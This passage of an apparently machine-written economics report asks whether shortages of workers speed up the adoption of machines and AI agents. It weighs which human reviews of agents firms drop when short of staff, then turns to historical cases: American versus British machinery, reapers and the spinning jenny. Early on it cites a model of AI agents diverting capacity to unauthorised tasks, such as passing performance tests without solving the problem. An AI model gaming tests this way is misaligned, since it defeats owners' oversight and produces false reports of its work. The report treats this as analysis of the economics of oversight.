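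Outsiders can bear part of the loss even without a shortage, but a shortage makes this more likely to change the firm's decision about whether to review. At a wage of £40, the insurer would review any agent it used, because each review costs £10 and saves it £15. At £70, it would review only if it had to bear at least £583 of the loss.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a firm's budget for verification rises with the share of the damage it has to pay for, so stricter liability leads to more checking. Where harm is diffuse or the law is weakly enforced, the budget shrinks and expensive checks disappear. The paper adds that one firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use. Because the firm gets only part of this benefit, it checks less than would be best for society.

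Some harm may fall on the whole economy. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divert part of their computing capacity from the work their owners want to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a shared loss that destroys part of its output. Each firm treats that chance as given, so firms in the one-sector version can invest too much in AI capacity. With two sectors, they can also invest too little in one of them.

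Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. Increasing verification spending alone may not, because if all firms do it, wages rise and useful work by agents becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the reduction in diverted capacity. The model does not include a shortage of reviewers, but it gives a reason firms might check too little even if each weighs its own costs correctly.

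### Which safeguards firms are likely to drop first

If firms drop safeguards when skilled time is scarce, they should start with those that use the most of it for each pound of loss they prevent. A second person's sign-off is a likely candidate because the first reviewer has already caught most of the errors. If a firm already uses the agent from the example, but on work where an uncaught error costs £2,000, the first review prevents £60 of loss per task. A second reviewer who catches 75% of the remaining errors prevents only another £15. At a wage of £40, the second review is worth its £10 cost. At £70 it costs £17.50, so the firm drops it and keeps the first.

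A staff shortage can also lead a firm to drop the checks between the steps of a longer job, because checking only the last step saves human time. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, that final check catches every failure, but a real reviewer may miss an early mistake that later steps have hidden.

Firms are likely to feel pressure next to cut full review of output and approval before each action, because both take more time as the agent's workload grows. A firm may keep the approval step, especially if a regulator or client requires it, but give staff less time to read each request. Firms can easily postpone testing after updates and practice for staff who can take over from the agent, because both use skilled workers' time now and help only if something goes wrong later.

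Firms will probably keep limits on agents' access during a staff shortage. If an engineer spends 20 hours restricting what an agent can do, and the agent then handles 10,000 tasks, the limits cost 14p per task even at £70 an hour. They break even if they prevent one £500 loss in about every 3,600 tasks. Firms will probably keep automatic logs too, but with fewer people to read them, the logs will mostly help to explain errors after the damage is done.

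A firm can review less work without weakening oversight. Errors cause more damage in some tasks than in others, so a firm with few reviewers can send them only the work where their time prevents the most damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of triage, which resembles how Dayos's help desk sorts requests. The paper recommends keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have serious effects. A shortage weakens oversight only if firms also stop reviewing these actions or can no longer identify them.

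### Reasons to doubt the prediction

Firms may not automate whole tasks. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often cheaper than full automation because the last gains in accuracy cost the most. They applied their model to computer vision, which is used for tasks such as inspecting images. For an individual firm, the work worth automating accounted for about 11% of the pay for tasks exposed to this technology. Most of the savings came from partial automation, which would keep people involved in the work.

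This objection is weaker for AI agents than it appears. Li and colleagues find that when many firms share one AI service, which spreads the development cost, they automate most of each task they use it for. Firms usually buy agents this way. Their model also requires each task to reach a set level of accuracy, so it leaves out firms that save money by accepting more errors, as the insurer does when it drops review. People who do the rest of a task also may not check the agent's part.

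A stronger objection is that software can reduce the need for human review. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of document work from financial services on four AI models. With a plain tool, a reviewer had to check everything because nothing indicated which answers were doubtful. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share that needed review fell to 49%. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 test configurations.

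If the insurer's agent similarly flagged 49% of claims for review, and all its errors were among them, the reviewed agent would cost about £15.60 per claim at a wage of £70 an hour, compared with £22 for the unreviewed agent. Review would remain worthwhile until reviewers earned about £122 an hour. A shortage could then speed up adoption without reducing the number of errors reviewers catch.

Whether this works depends on the task. When Ahuja's tools summarised real company filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Having the AI recheck its own work cut the share that needed human review a little further, to 44%, but the remaining errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 configurations. Rechecking also did not detectably improve accuracy. Four of the six kinds of work used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than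 real ones, so the results may be worse in practice.

Using one AI to check another also risks what *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls false confidence, because similar systems may miss the same errors. Suppose the insurer replaces its reviewers with an AI checker that costs £1 per claim and appears to catch 75% of errors. The insurer expects a total cost of £8. If the checker in fact catches only 25%, the true cost is £18, and 3% of claims go out wrong instead of 1%. That is still cheaper than having no check, but the insurer may stop human review of its riskiest claims because it believes the checker has replaced it.

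Finally, a lack of reviewers may delay adoption. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and, if the agents produce more than that, slowing them down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. A firm that cannot hire has only the first two options. If the insurer has 200 hours of reviewers' time a week and each review takes 0.25 hours, its agents could handle at most 800 claims a week, however long the backlog.

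Firms have a reason to accept such a limit when errors are expensive. If each uncaught error costs £1,500, the insurer in the example prefers workers even at a wage of £70. If it has no workers to spare and settling a claim is worth £30, it does better to leave the claim waiting than to give it to an unreviewed agent at an expected cost of £62. If each uncaught error costs £500, the agent's expected cost falls to £22, and the insurer gains £8 per claim by using it.

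## Historical comparison: American and British machinery in the nineteenth century

In theory, labour scarcity can either speed up or slow down the adoption of machines, so the question needs evidence. The longest-running historical debate on this compares the United States and Britain in the first half of the nineteenth century. Wages were higher in America, and some American trades used more advanced machinery, even though Britain was the leading industrial country.

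### What the British engineers reported

In 1851, American exhibits at the Crystal Palace in London surprised British visitors. Two years later, British commissioners travelled to an exhibition in New York, found that it had not opened on time, and toured American workshops instead. Two of the commissioners, George Wallis and Joseph Whitworth, the world's leading maker of machine tools, wrote reports for Parliament. Whitworth found that Americans used machines wherever they could, and thought this was because labour was scarce and expensive.

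James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, used these reports to identify the industries the engineers admired. Whitworth thought that labour-saving machinery achieved more in woodworking than in any other branch of manufacturing. He timed gun workers assembling a rifle stock, and the British government was so impressed that it sent a committee to America, where the committee bought machines of this kind. Wallis described furniture factories that made most of the parts by machine, and hardware makers who ground hinge joints on steam-driven stones to avoid filing them. American clockmakers even exported to countries where labour and materials were cheaper, which Whitworth attributed to their enterprise and use of machinery.

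The engineers did not admire every American industry. Wallis thought that the preparation of raw silk had gone backwards since 1844, and he saw no important difference from Europe in leather and furs. The comparison in cotton was mixed. An American weaver often tended four looms, while an English weaver would tend two, and in 1850 the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, had 1.07 looms per worker, against 0.76 in the United Kingdom. But the Lowell mills had only 34.5 spindles per worker, against 63.4 in the United Kingdom, though part of that gap may reflect differences in how mills combined spinning and weaving.

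American visitors to Britain could be just as impressed. *Labor Scarcity and the Problem of American Industrial Efficiency in the 1850's* (Temin, 1966) quotes Abram Hewitt, an American who toured British rolling mills in 1867. Hewitt wrote home that the mills used hydraulic cranes everywhere and employed fewer than half as many men for the same work.

### Land, wages and workers who were hard to hire

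The economist Erwin Rothbarth (1946) and later Habakkuk (1962) traced American mechanisation to abundant land, which let Americans earn a good living from farming. Manufacturers had to pay high wages to attract workers away from farms, so they used more machinery and fewer workers.

American factory wages were higher than British ones. James and Skinner calculate that in 1850 an unskilled British worker outside farming earned about 76% of the American wage. Hired farm workers earned similar money wages in both countries, but an American who owned a farm also earned income from the land, and factories had to compete with that too.

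Habakkuk also stressed that workers were hard to get. Information and transport were expensive, so a manufacturer who wanted more workers soon had to raise wages to find them. Suppose a mill employs 50 people at $240 a year and has to offer $260 to attract ten more. If it pays everyone the same, its wage bill rises from $12,000 to $15,600. The ten new workers therefore cost $360 each, so a machine that does one worker's job for $300 a year is worth buying. It would not be worth buying if the mill could hire as many people as it liked at $260. In the extreme case, no realistic offer brings in another worker and the vacancy stays unfilled.

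Habakkuk also believed that skilled workers earned a smaller premium over unskilled workers in America than in Britain. He thought machines needed skilled workers, so a small premium would make it cheaper to replace unskilled workers with machines and skilled workers.

Historians divide the thesis into two claims. The "more machines" claim is that American manufacturers used more capital per worker than British ones. The "better machines" claim is that scarcity also led Americans to improve their technology faster. Neither follows from high wages alone, because Acemoglu showed that the effect of scarcity depends on whether technology is labour-saving. The debate since the 1960s has mostly been about the first claim.

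Habakkuk himself saw a difficulty with the labour-scarcity argument. If expensive American workers built the machines, then American machines were expensive too, and British manufacturers could have replaced their cheap workers with cheap machines. He suggested that Americans could import machines. But Britain banned machinery exports until 1843, and in gunmaking Britain bought American machines.

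### The problem of high interest rates

Temin turned the argument into a simple model in which farms use land and labour, and factories use labour and capital. More land draws workers to the farms and leaves fewer in the factories, so each factory worker has more capital to work with. Wages rise, but the return on another unit of capital falls, so the interest rate should be lower than in a country with little land.

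American interest rates were higher than British ones. James and Skinner estimate that, after expected inflation, rates from 1821 to 1860 averaged about 5.1% on New England municipal bonds and 3.5% on British government bonds. Labour was expensive in America, but capital was even more expensive, so Temin concluded that American factories must have had less capital per worker than British ones.

High interest rates can cancel out the effect of high wages. Suppose a machine costs £1,000 in either country and never wears out, so its annual cost is the interest, £35 in Britain and £51 in America. If it saves £36 a year in labour in Britain, it saves £48 in America, where wages are a third higher, so only the British firm buys it.

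If a different machine costs the same but lasts only ten years, each firm must also set aside £100 a year to replace it. The annual cost is about £135 in Britain and £151 in America. If this machine saves labour worth £120 in Britain and £160 in America, only the American firm buys it. High wages combined with high interest rates therefore favour machines that wear out sooner. This fits the view of British manufacturers, who considered American machine tools and woodworking machinery flimsy.

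Robert Fogel (1967) objected that Temin's conclusion depended on how he specified the model. If farming and manufacturing both use land, labour and capital, abundant land can again lead to more capital per factory worker. Summers and Clarke (1980) showed that demand for food also matters. If people buy little more food when it becomes cheaper, abundant land lowers food prices and farm wages, which pushes workers into factories and makes factory labour less scarce.

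Alexander Field (1983) instead compared estimates of how much capital each country had. According to figures James and Skinner take from his work, Britain had more than twice as much capital as the United States and a labour force of about the same size. Field also found that Americans ran their machines faster and for longer, as one would expect where capital is expensive. A visitor who saw a few workers tending fast machines could therefore have overestimated the factory's capital.

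### Why only a few industries stood out

James and Skinner argue that the engineers and the economists were both right, but about different industries. They grouped the trades the engineers had singled out: farm implements, furniture and other woodwork, machinery, hardware, nails, clocks and guns. These made up only 7% of American manufacturing output in 1849. Their workers averaged $329 a year, compared with $237 in the rest of manufacturing, largely because more of them were skilled.

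James and Skinner left out industries where machines did only a small part of the work. In shoemaking, for instance, only 321 of the 11,639 workers employed by companies in Lynn, Massachusetts, cut the shoes from the stock.

They then used 1849 census data to estimate how easily each group could replace one input with another. In the skilled trades, the elasticity of substitution between capital and natural resources was 0.81, compared with 1.71 in the rest of manufacturing. The lower figure means the skilled trades tended to use capital and resources together, so cheap wood and power made machines more worthwhile. Capital also replaced skilled workers more easily than unskilled ones, contrary to Habakkuk's view. Woodworking machines fit this pattern because they saved labour but wasted wood, which was cheap in America and expensive in Britain.

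To compare the two countries, James and Skinner built a model of an economy with farming and both kinds of manufacturing. They fitted it to the United States in 1849, then replaced the American quantities of land, labour and capital with British ones. Britain had about one-seventh as much land as the United States.

| Capital per worker | United States | Britain (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled trades | $539 | $413 |
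| Other manufacturing | $559 | $848 |

American workers had about 30% more capital than British workers in the skilled trades and about 34% less in the rest of manufacturing. Wages and returns on capital were both higher in America, as in the historical data. Both could be higher because tariffs and transport costs protected American manufacturers from cheaper British goods.

James and Skinner also tested how far land and hiring difficulties could explain the pattern. When they gave the American economy in their model only as much land as Britain, capital per worker fell by about 12% in both groups of industries. Abundant land therefore encouraged mechanisation, but it cannot by itself explain why only the skilled trades were ahead.

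In the model, making it twice as easy for factories to attract workers lowers capital per worker by 14% in the skilled trades and 15% elsewhere. This supports Habakkuk's view that hiring difficulties encouraged mechanisation, though the effect again appears in both groups. The difficulties act through wages, not through unfilled jobs.

The British figures for each group are simulated because no direct data were available, and they depend heavily on estimates of how easily one input can replace another. If every pair of inputs in manufacturing is equally easy to substitute, Britain has more capital per worker in the skilled trades too, at $773 or $791 depending on how easy substitution is assumed to be. America's lead in the skilled trades also disappears if skilled British workers earned a premium 20 percentage points larger, as Habakkuk believed. James and Skinner reject this larger premium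 because other wage data put it at roughly 60% to 70% in both countries by the 1850s.

Their explanation is still the most convincing of these, because it accounts for both the engineers' reports and the interest rates. But it gives labour scarcity a smaller role than Habakkuk did. Expensive skilled labour gave manufacturers a reason to mechanise, and cheap resources made machinery affordable despite high interest rates.

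### When a farmer should buy a reaper

The economist Paul David studied how wages affect whether a farmer should buy a mechanical reaper. This horse-drawn machine cut grain that farm workers had previously cut by hand with a cradle, a type of scythe. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but American farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s (Rhodes, 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*).

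David's explanation was that most farms had been too small. A reaper costs about the same each year however much grain it cuts, while the wages it saves grow with the acreage. It therefore pays only above a certain acreage, the threshold. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out the calculation. Let C be the price of the reaper, d the share of its value lost each year and r the interest rate. Its annual cost is

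c = (d + r/2)C

The interest rate is halved because, on average over the machine's life, only about half the price is still tied up in it. If the reaper saves L days of work per acre and a day's work costs w, the threshold in acres is

S = c / (Lw)

Suppose a reaper costs $120, lasts ten years and saves a third of a day's work per acre, and the interest rate is 6%. The annual cost is 0.13 × $120, or $15.60. If harvest workers earn $1 a day, the reaper saves 33 cents per acre, so the threshold above which it is worth buying is about 47 acres of grain. At $1.25 a day, the threshold falls to 37 acres, and at $1.50 to 31. A farmer with 40 acres of grain would keep using cradles at $1 a day but buy a reaper at $1.25 or $1.50.

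These figures are only illustrative, but they give a threshold close to David's estimate for the early 1850s, which *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* puts at 46 acres. This was 21 acres more than the average farm had in grain, but the gap shrank to five acres within a few years. Farms grew, but David thought the fall in the threshold mattered more. Railway building and other construction in the Midwest had increased the demand for workers, which made labour more expensive relative to reapers.

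### Farmers who shared or hired reapers

David's calculation assumes that each farmer buys a reaper for one farm. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, checked this against McCormick's sales ledgers. In random samples, 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859 had two or more joint buyers. Other buyers used their reapers to work for their neighbours. One customer of Manny, another reaper maker, reported using a machine on about fifteen farms besides his own.

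Sharing a reaper removes most of the disadvantage of a small farm. In the example, two neighbours with 25 acres each have 50 acres together, enough to justify a reaper at a wage of $1. One machine could cut about 110 acres in a harvest, which would lower its cost to 14 cents per acre. At any hire charge between 14 and 33 cents, both the owner and a neighbour with ten acres would gain. Actual charges in 1852 were 50 to 75 cents, perhaps because they also covered horses and a driver.

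Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, later found that surprisingly many early buyers had small farms, and that local markets for reaping services helped the reaper spread quickly. Pomfret, however, found no evidence that farmers shared reapers in Ontario, where the threshold calculation predicted their spread fairly well.

When farmers can hire a reaper, the size of the farm matters much less, but wages still matter because each farmer compares the hire charge with the cost of the labour it saves. Lu, Reardon and Zilberman describe in *Supply Chain Design and Adoption of Indivisible Technology* how dealers or larger farms can buy such equipment and rent it to smaller ones. Likewise, if firms can rent an AI agent by the task, even a small firm with one vacancy can use it, provided connecting it to the firm's systems costs little.

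Olmstead also questioned David's figures. An Illinois agricultural committee in the 1850s assumed that a reaper lasted five years, and Manny's credit terms in 1860 implied an interest rate of 29%. In the example, a five-year life and 10% interest would raise the threshold at a wage of $1 from 47 to 90 acres. Olmstead first reported that correcting two of David's figures more than doubled the threshold, but in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979) he accepted his critic Lewis Jones's calculation that the increase was about 93%. At the higher threshold, few farms would have been large enough to justify their own reaper, which makes sharing more important to the explanation.

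David had also assumed that the reaper did not improve much, but Olmstead pointed out that the crude machines of the 1830s had become far more reliable by the 1860s. Later models could also rake the cut grain, so they needed one operator instead of two. If an improved reaper saves half a day per acre instead of a third, the threshold in the example falls to 31 acres even if the wage stays at $1. A rise in the wage to $1.50 would have the same effect, so sales figures alone cannot show which of the two made farmers buy. Pomfret found that in Ontario better design mattered most, then larger grain acreages, then changes in wages and machine prices.

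Finally, a large grain acreage may be partly a result of owning a reaper. According to an American agricultural report for 1862, reapers had put farmers "above the contingency of finding extra hands" at harvest, so they could confidently sow more. The report also suggests that farmers valued the machine as protection against being unable to find workers. David's calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes that farmers can always hire at the going wage.

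### Limits of comparing two countries

American wages were higher than British wages, yet most of American manufacturing probably had less capital per worker, so expensive labour does not always lead to more capital-intensive production. It is much harder to measure how much labour scarcity contributed where America was ahead. American manufacturers also had cheaper wood and power, protection from imports, and customers who may have been more willing to accept standardised goods. With only two countries to compare, researchers cannot separate the effect of labour scarcity from the effects of these other factors.

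Changes over time are also inconclusive. Habakkuk thought immigration after the 1840s made American workers easier to hire, which should have weakened the incentive to mechanise. Yet capital per worker in American manufacturing overtook the British level in the 1880s, and by 1890 it was $1,535, compared with $1,176 in Britain. Earlier scarcity may have started a run of labour-saving improvements that continued after hiring became easier, as David argued, but science and growing markets could also have contributed.

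The comparison also provides little evidence about how well weavers oversaw their machines. An American weaver with four looms could give each one only half as much attention as an English weaver with two. That would have reduced oversight if the looms were otherwise the same, but not necessarily if the American ones broke down less often or stopped by themselves when a thread snapped. We cannot tell from the number of looms per weaver whether more faulty cloth got through, and accident rates are a more direct measure of safety.

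## Wage records: did high wages bring about British industrialisation?

Habakkuk's thesis concerns America, where wages were higher than in Britain. Robert Allen makes a similar argument about Britain. He argues that eighteenth-century British wages were higher than almost anywhere else, and high relative to the cost of capital and energy, so labour-saving machines were profitable in Britain but not elsewhere. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) tests this argument on the spinning jenny. Spinners turned the jenny by hand, so the test covers wages and the cost of capital but not cheap energy.

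A woman at a spinning wheel made one thread at a time. The jenny, which the Lancashire weaver James Hargreaves developed in the 1760s, ran a row of spindles off one wheel. By 1788, Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies for spinning cotton. The French had obtained a jenny from Lancashire in 1771 and their government had promoted copies, but France had only about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories.

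### What a jenny saved

Allen calculates the annual return to a woman who buys a 24-spindle jenny to use at home. Let J be its price, m the yearly cost of repairs and w a day's wage. If the jenny saves ΔL days of work a year and lasts ten years, the return is the r that solves

J = Σ (wΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, summed over t = 1 to 10

The days saved depend on how much she spins. If she spins on Y days a year, for a fraction D of each day, and produces P times as much per hour with the jenny, then

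ΔL = YD(1 − 1/P)

In Allen's central case, a woman spins for 40% of the day on 250 days, which equals 100 full days. The spinning jenny triples her output per hour, so she can do the same work in about 33 full days, saving 67.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Day's wage | 6¼ pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Value of labour saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
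| Repairs per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15%, so the jenny was a good purchase in England and a poor one in France. For India, Allen had to estimate both the jenny's price and women's wages, and found a return of −5.2%. Many of the other inputs are also uncertain; the repair costs, for instance, come from a hand-operated spinning machine used in India in the 1950s. When Allen varied D and P, the return ranged from 12% to 59% in England and reached 15% in France in only one of nine cases.

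Allen also uses these returns to explain why the jenny was invented in England. Nobody had a reason to pay for developing a machine that spinners would not use. Hargreaves spent several years perfecting the jenny with a merchant's support, and Allen estimates the cost at no more than £500.

England had cheaper jennies as well as higher wages, and on the figures here, the cheaper jennies did more to make the machine profitable there. At the exchange rate in Allen's sources, two sous to the penny, an English spinner earned 39% more than a French one, but a jenny cost 67% more in France. If the French spinner could have bought a jenny at the English price, with repairs still at 10% of the price, her return would have been about 22%. If she had instead earned the English wage but paid the French price, it would have been just under 15%.

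### How much yarn a spinner would make

Like the reaper, the jenny was profitable only if it did enough work. Allen calculated that to return 15%, it had to save 40 days' work a year in England and 93 in France. A spinner made about a pound of yarn a day on a wheel, and the jenny saved two-thirds of a day per pound, so it had to spin about 60 pounds a year in England and 140 in France.

Allen's spinner makes 100 pounds, which lies between the two thresholds. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that she would not buy an expensive machine and then leave it idle for two-thirds of her former working time. They assume that she keeps working 100 days and makes 300 pounds, above both thresholds. The return then rises to 138.8% in England and 53.5% in France, so relative prices cannot explain why the French did not adopt the jenny.

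In *The Spinning Jenny*, Allen (2011) replied that the jenny was still much more profitable in England than in France. This does not answer the objection, because a French spinner needed only a return good enough to justify buying a jenny. In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) accepted that steady hours and rising output were more realistic assumptions, but argued that the calculation must include related work such as reeling and carding, which prepares the cotton for spinning. With these tasks included, Allen again found that the jenny paid in England but not in France.

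Allen estimates that a pound of yarn took one day to spin by hand and another 1.07 days to prepare and reel. In a simplified calculation, a woman who did all of this herself could make 48 pounds in 100 days with a wheel. With a jenny that spun three times as fast, she could make only 71 pounds, because preparing and reeling would take as long as before. If the price of yarn just covers the labour of making it by hand, her return on buying the jenny is about 22% in England, while in France the jenny never earns back its price. Even a jenny six times as fast as a wheel would return only about 3% in France.

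The result depends on who did the carding. If a French spinner's children or neighbours could card cheaply, she could keep the jenny running and earn closer to the 53.5%. She would also need buyers for the extra yarn. In a later paper, *The spinning jenny and the guillotine*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2014) make demand part of the explanation, because consumers' incomes determined whether producers could sell enough to cover the cost of the machine.

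### What spinners earned

In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider challenge the claim that spinners' wages were high. Allen's figures for the years before 1750 came from a handful of estimates, several of them from pamphlets written to promote one branch of the cloth trade. Humphries and Schneider instead collected records of what spinners produced and earned, including employers' accounts. Their later paper, *Losing the Thread*, uses 4,283 observations of daily wages and finds that the vast majority around 1750 were below eight pence, which Allen had taken as the pay for a full day.

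Allen replies that these records do not give the hours worked. Some of them come from spinning schools and poor relief, where the workers were learners or people who could not support themselves. Allen had assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time and so earned 3.2 pence a day, which is close to the average in the new records after 1730. Humphries and Schneider answer that poor women had little reason to turn down work. They think many spun long hours whenever they could get fibre, and that most of the recorded wages are for full days.

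This disagreement matters less to the jenny's profitability than it seems, because Allen's original formula uses the wage and the time worked only to calculate the spinner's yearly earnings. A woman who earns 6¼ pence on each of 100 full days gets the same return from a jenny as one who earns 2½ pence on each of 250. Hours matter more for the comparison with France, because English labour would look too expensive if a recorded day's wage were really pay for several days' work. That comparison needs records of French spinners' actual pay, but Humphries and Schneider point out that Allen relies on commentators' claims instead.

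The two sides also draw different conclusions from the same source, Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade. Guest put the cost of spinning a pound of cotton at nine pence in 1760. Allen divides this by the daily pay of female servants and concludes that spinning a pound took 1.09 days. But Guest also wrote that a weaver needed three helpers to prepare and spin 12 pounds in about 14 days. Humphries and Schneider assume that half of this labour went into spinning, which gives 0.57 pounds per spinner per day. At nine pence a pound, a spinner would earn about five pence a day instead of Allen's eight.

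Merchants who paid spinners by the pound cared more about the price per pound than the daily wage. If expensive labour prompted the invention of the spinning jenny, the price per pound should have risen beforehand. Humphries and Schneider find no significant trend over time in 2,187 observations of this price, and no rise around 1760. Allen had earlier reported that spinners' daily earnings peaked at 12 pence in the early 1770s, but left this figure out of the 2018 reply. The price records are strong evidence against the claim that rising spinning costs prompted the invention, though most of the evidence on spinning concerns wool, and the first jennies spun cotton.

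A shortage is still possible when prices are steady. Humphries and Schneider describe Suffolk merchants who met each year to fix what they paid spinners. If this held prices down, a shortage of spinners would have left weavers waiting for yarn without raising wages. Humphries and Schneider accept that some regions had trouble getting cotton yarn at particular times. A merchant in such a region, like a modern firm with unfilled vacancies, could have wanted a machine even though the wage had not changed.

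They also think the jenny was meant to make children more productive. Its low wheel forced adults to stoop, while a contemporary saw children aged nine to twelve work it easily. This would make cheap child labour part of the reason to mechanise. Allen responds to the more general claim that low wages encouraged mechanisation by noting that women worked both the spinning wheel and the jenny, so a jenny saved less money when their wages were lower.

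### What London builders earned

Allen's wider comparison of British and foreign wages relies heavily on the pay of building workers. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, shows that the London figures were daily rates from bills that large contractors sent to institutions such as Westminster Abbey and Greenwich Hospital, not wages. Each rate had to cover the worker's pay and the contractor's tools, supervision, profit and long waits for payment.

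The pay books of William Kempster, a contractor at St Paul's Cathedral, show that his masons typically earned 26 pence a day between 1700 and 1708, 21% less than the average of 32.8 pence in the standard London series for the same years. Labourers at St Paul's earned about 17 pence, 32% less than the 25 pence in the series. Stephenson concludes that London building workers in general earned 20–30% less than historians had believed.

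Allen accepts at most a smaller correction. Kempster's payments to masons cluster at 24 and 30 pence, and the higher figure matches Allen's own series. Averaging the two grades of mason lowers that series by 8%, and similar reasoning lowers labourers' pay by 17%. Allen adds that most building workers were on piece rates and could earn more by working faster. Much of the disagreement about masons comes from the choice of comparison, because the average of 27.3 pence that Kempster paid them is only 9% below the 30 pence he charged the cathedral, but 17% below the standard series.

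The correction could change Britain's position relative to its neighbours. According to the Economic History Society's *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, cutting the wage estimates by 25% would put London labourers at the lower end of the advanced economies of north-west Europe. Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, finds that English wages were no higher than elsewhere in Europe once comparisons include the new evidence. Allen objects that Stephenson also raised the continental figures by more than the sources justify.

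Stephenson's evidence is convincing about what workers took home, which matters for living standards. It is less decisive about the incentive to buy machines, because the employer's cost of a day's work includes supervision as well as pay. It also has little effect on the jenny calculation, which uses spinners' earnings rather than builders'.

### Why a high wage need not mean expensive labour

Even if British wages were high, British labour may not have been expensive. Suppose an English weaver earns 12 pence a day and makes three yards of cloth, while a French weaver earns eight pence and makes one and a half. Labour costs four pence a yard in England and 5⅓ pence in France. A machine that makes cloth for five pence a yard would save money only in France, even though wages are lower there.

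In their 2014 paper *Precocious Albion*, the economic historians Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argue that British workers were better fed and more skilled than continental ones, so their higher wages reflected higher productivity. Some of Allen's evidence for high wages would fit this view equally well. English men were taller than most Europeans, and by the 1760s wheat had largely replaced coarser grains in English bread. Good wages can pay for a good diet, but well-fed workers can also get more done and so earn more.

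A historian cannot tell from wages alone whether high pay reflects scarce labour or skilled labour. Suppose masons' pay in a town rises from 24 to 30 pence a day. If masons have become scarce and work as before, the labour cost of each yard of wall rises by 25%, and builders have a new reason to look for machines. If masons have become better trained and build 25% more wall in a day, the labour cost per yard is unchanged. To tell the two cases apart, a historian needs to know what employers paid per unit of work, or how much each worker produced.

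Skill can also lead to mechanisation directly, because skilled workers can build and maintain machines. A country with many skilled workers may therefore have both high wages and many machines, even if the wages did not cause the mechanisation.

### Industry in low-wage counties

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) finds that between the 1760s and 1830s, English industry grew in places that began with low wages and high mechanical skills. If high wages had driven industrialisation within England, industry should have grown fastest where wages were highest. The 2020 version of the paper reports that low wages and mechanical skills strongly explain the growth of the textile industry across 41 English counties, while literacy, access to capital and closeness to coal do not. The finding about coal also counts against Allen's claim about cheap energy,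 at least for early textiles.

*The Last Crusade*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, explains how Kelly and colleagues measured skill. They used the 1851 census, which recorded men's ages and occupations, to count the blacksmiths, millwrights, watchmakers, toolmakers and similar craftsmen over 60. Most of these men would have begun their apprenticeships around the 1790s, so their number indicates how much skill each county had then.

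*The Last Crusade* also describes the trade model behind the prediction. A region with poor soil has little to gain from farming, so when cheaper transport lets it buy food from elsewhere, its unskilled workers move into manufacturing. Skilled craftsmen become more valuable when they have many unskilled workers alongside them, so their pay rises and more of them come. In Acemoglu's terms, the machinery is labour-complementary, and plentiful unskilled labour encourages it.

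One weakness of the skill measure is that some of the craftsmen may have settled near the mills for work, since spinners were already using thousands of jennies by the 1790s. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid provide some evidence that skill came first. They find that watermills and highly skilled wrights, the craftsmen who built and maintained such machinery, together determined where English industry was located from the end of the thirteenth century to the eve of the Industrial Revolution.

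The county results also do not refute Allen's comparison between countries, because a county with low wages by English standards could still have had high wages by French ones. High wages might then help explain why the jenny spread in England and not in France, while skill explains why textiles grew in some English counties and not others.

### Who builds and mends the machine

As of 2026, historians have not settled the dispute. Allen's claim that a spinning jenny was a good purchase in England has held up well, since his critics' calculation makes the jenny even more profitable. His claim that it was a bad purchase in France is weaker, because it depends on a few prices and on who did the carding. The evidence that spinning became more expensive just before the jenny appeared is weaker still. Within England, skill explains the location of industry better than high wages do.

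Skill may also partly explain why jennies were so much cheaper in England. Somebody had to work out the dimensions of Hargreaves's machine, make the parts fit and repair it when it broke, although it needed no new science. A country with many toolmakers and millwrights could probably do this at lower cost. Allen sets yearly repairs at 10% of the jenny's price in both countries and assumes that it is always in working order.

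Breakdowns could greatly reduce the return on a spinning jenny. In the calculation by Gragnolati and colleagues, a French spinner uses her jenny on 100 days a year and earns a return of 53.5%. If nobody nearby could mend it and she had to go back to her wheel on 60 of those days, the return would fall to about 9%. The jenny would then be a poor investment, however scarce spinners were.

Labour scarcity may therefore not be enough to bring in machines where the people who install and correct them are also scarce. Natural experiments also suggest that scarcity and skill worked together. A mill owner who was short of spinners could replace them with machines if there was a good millwright nearby. Similarly, an office that cannot hire clerks can use an AI agent instead only if it has an engineer who can connect the agent to its accounts and correct its mistakes.

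## Natural experiments: what employers did when workers suddenly became scarce

The dispute over British wages shows how hard it is to tell scarce labour from skilled labour by looking at pay. Economists have avoided this problem by studying natural experiments such as wars, floods and changes in immigration law.

### British farms during the wars with France

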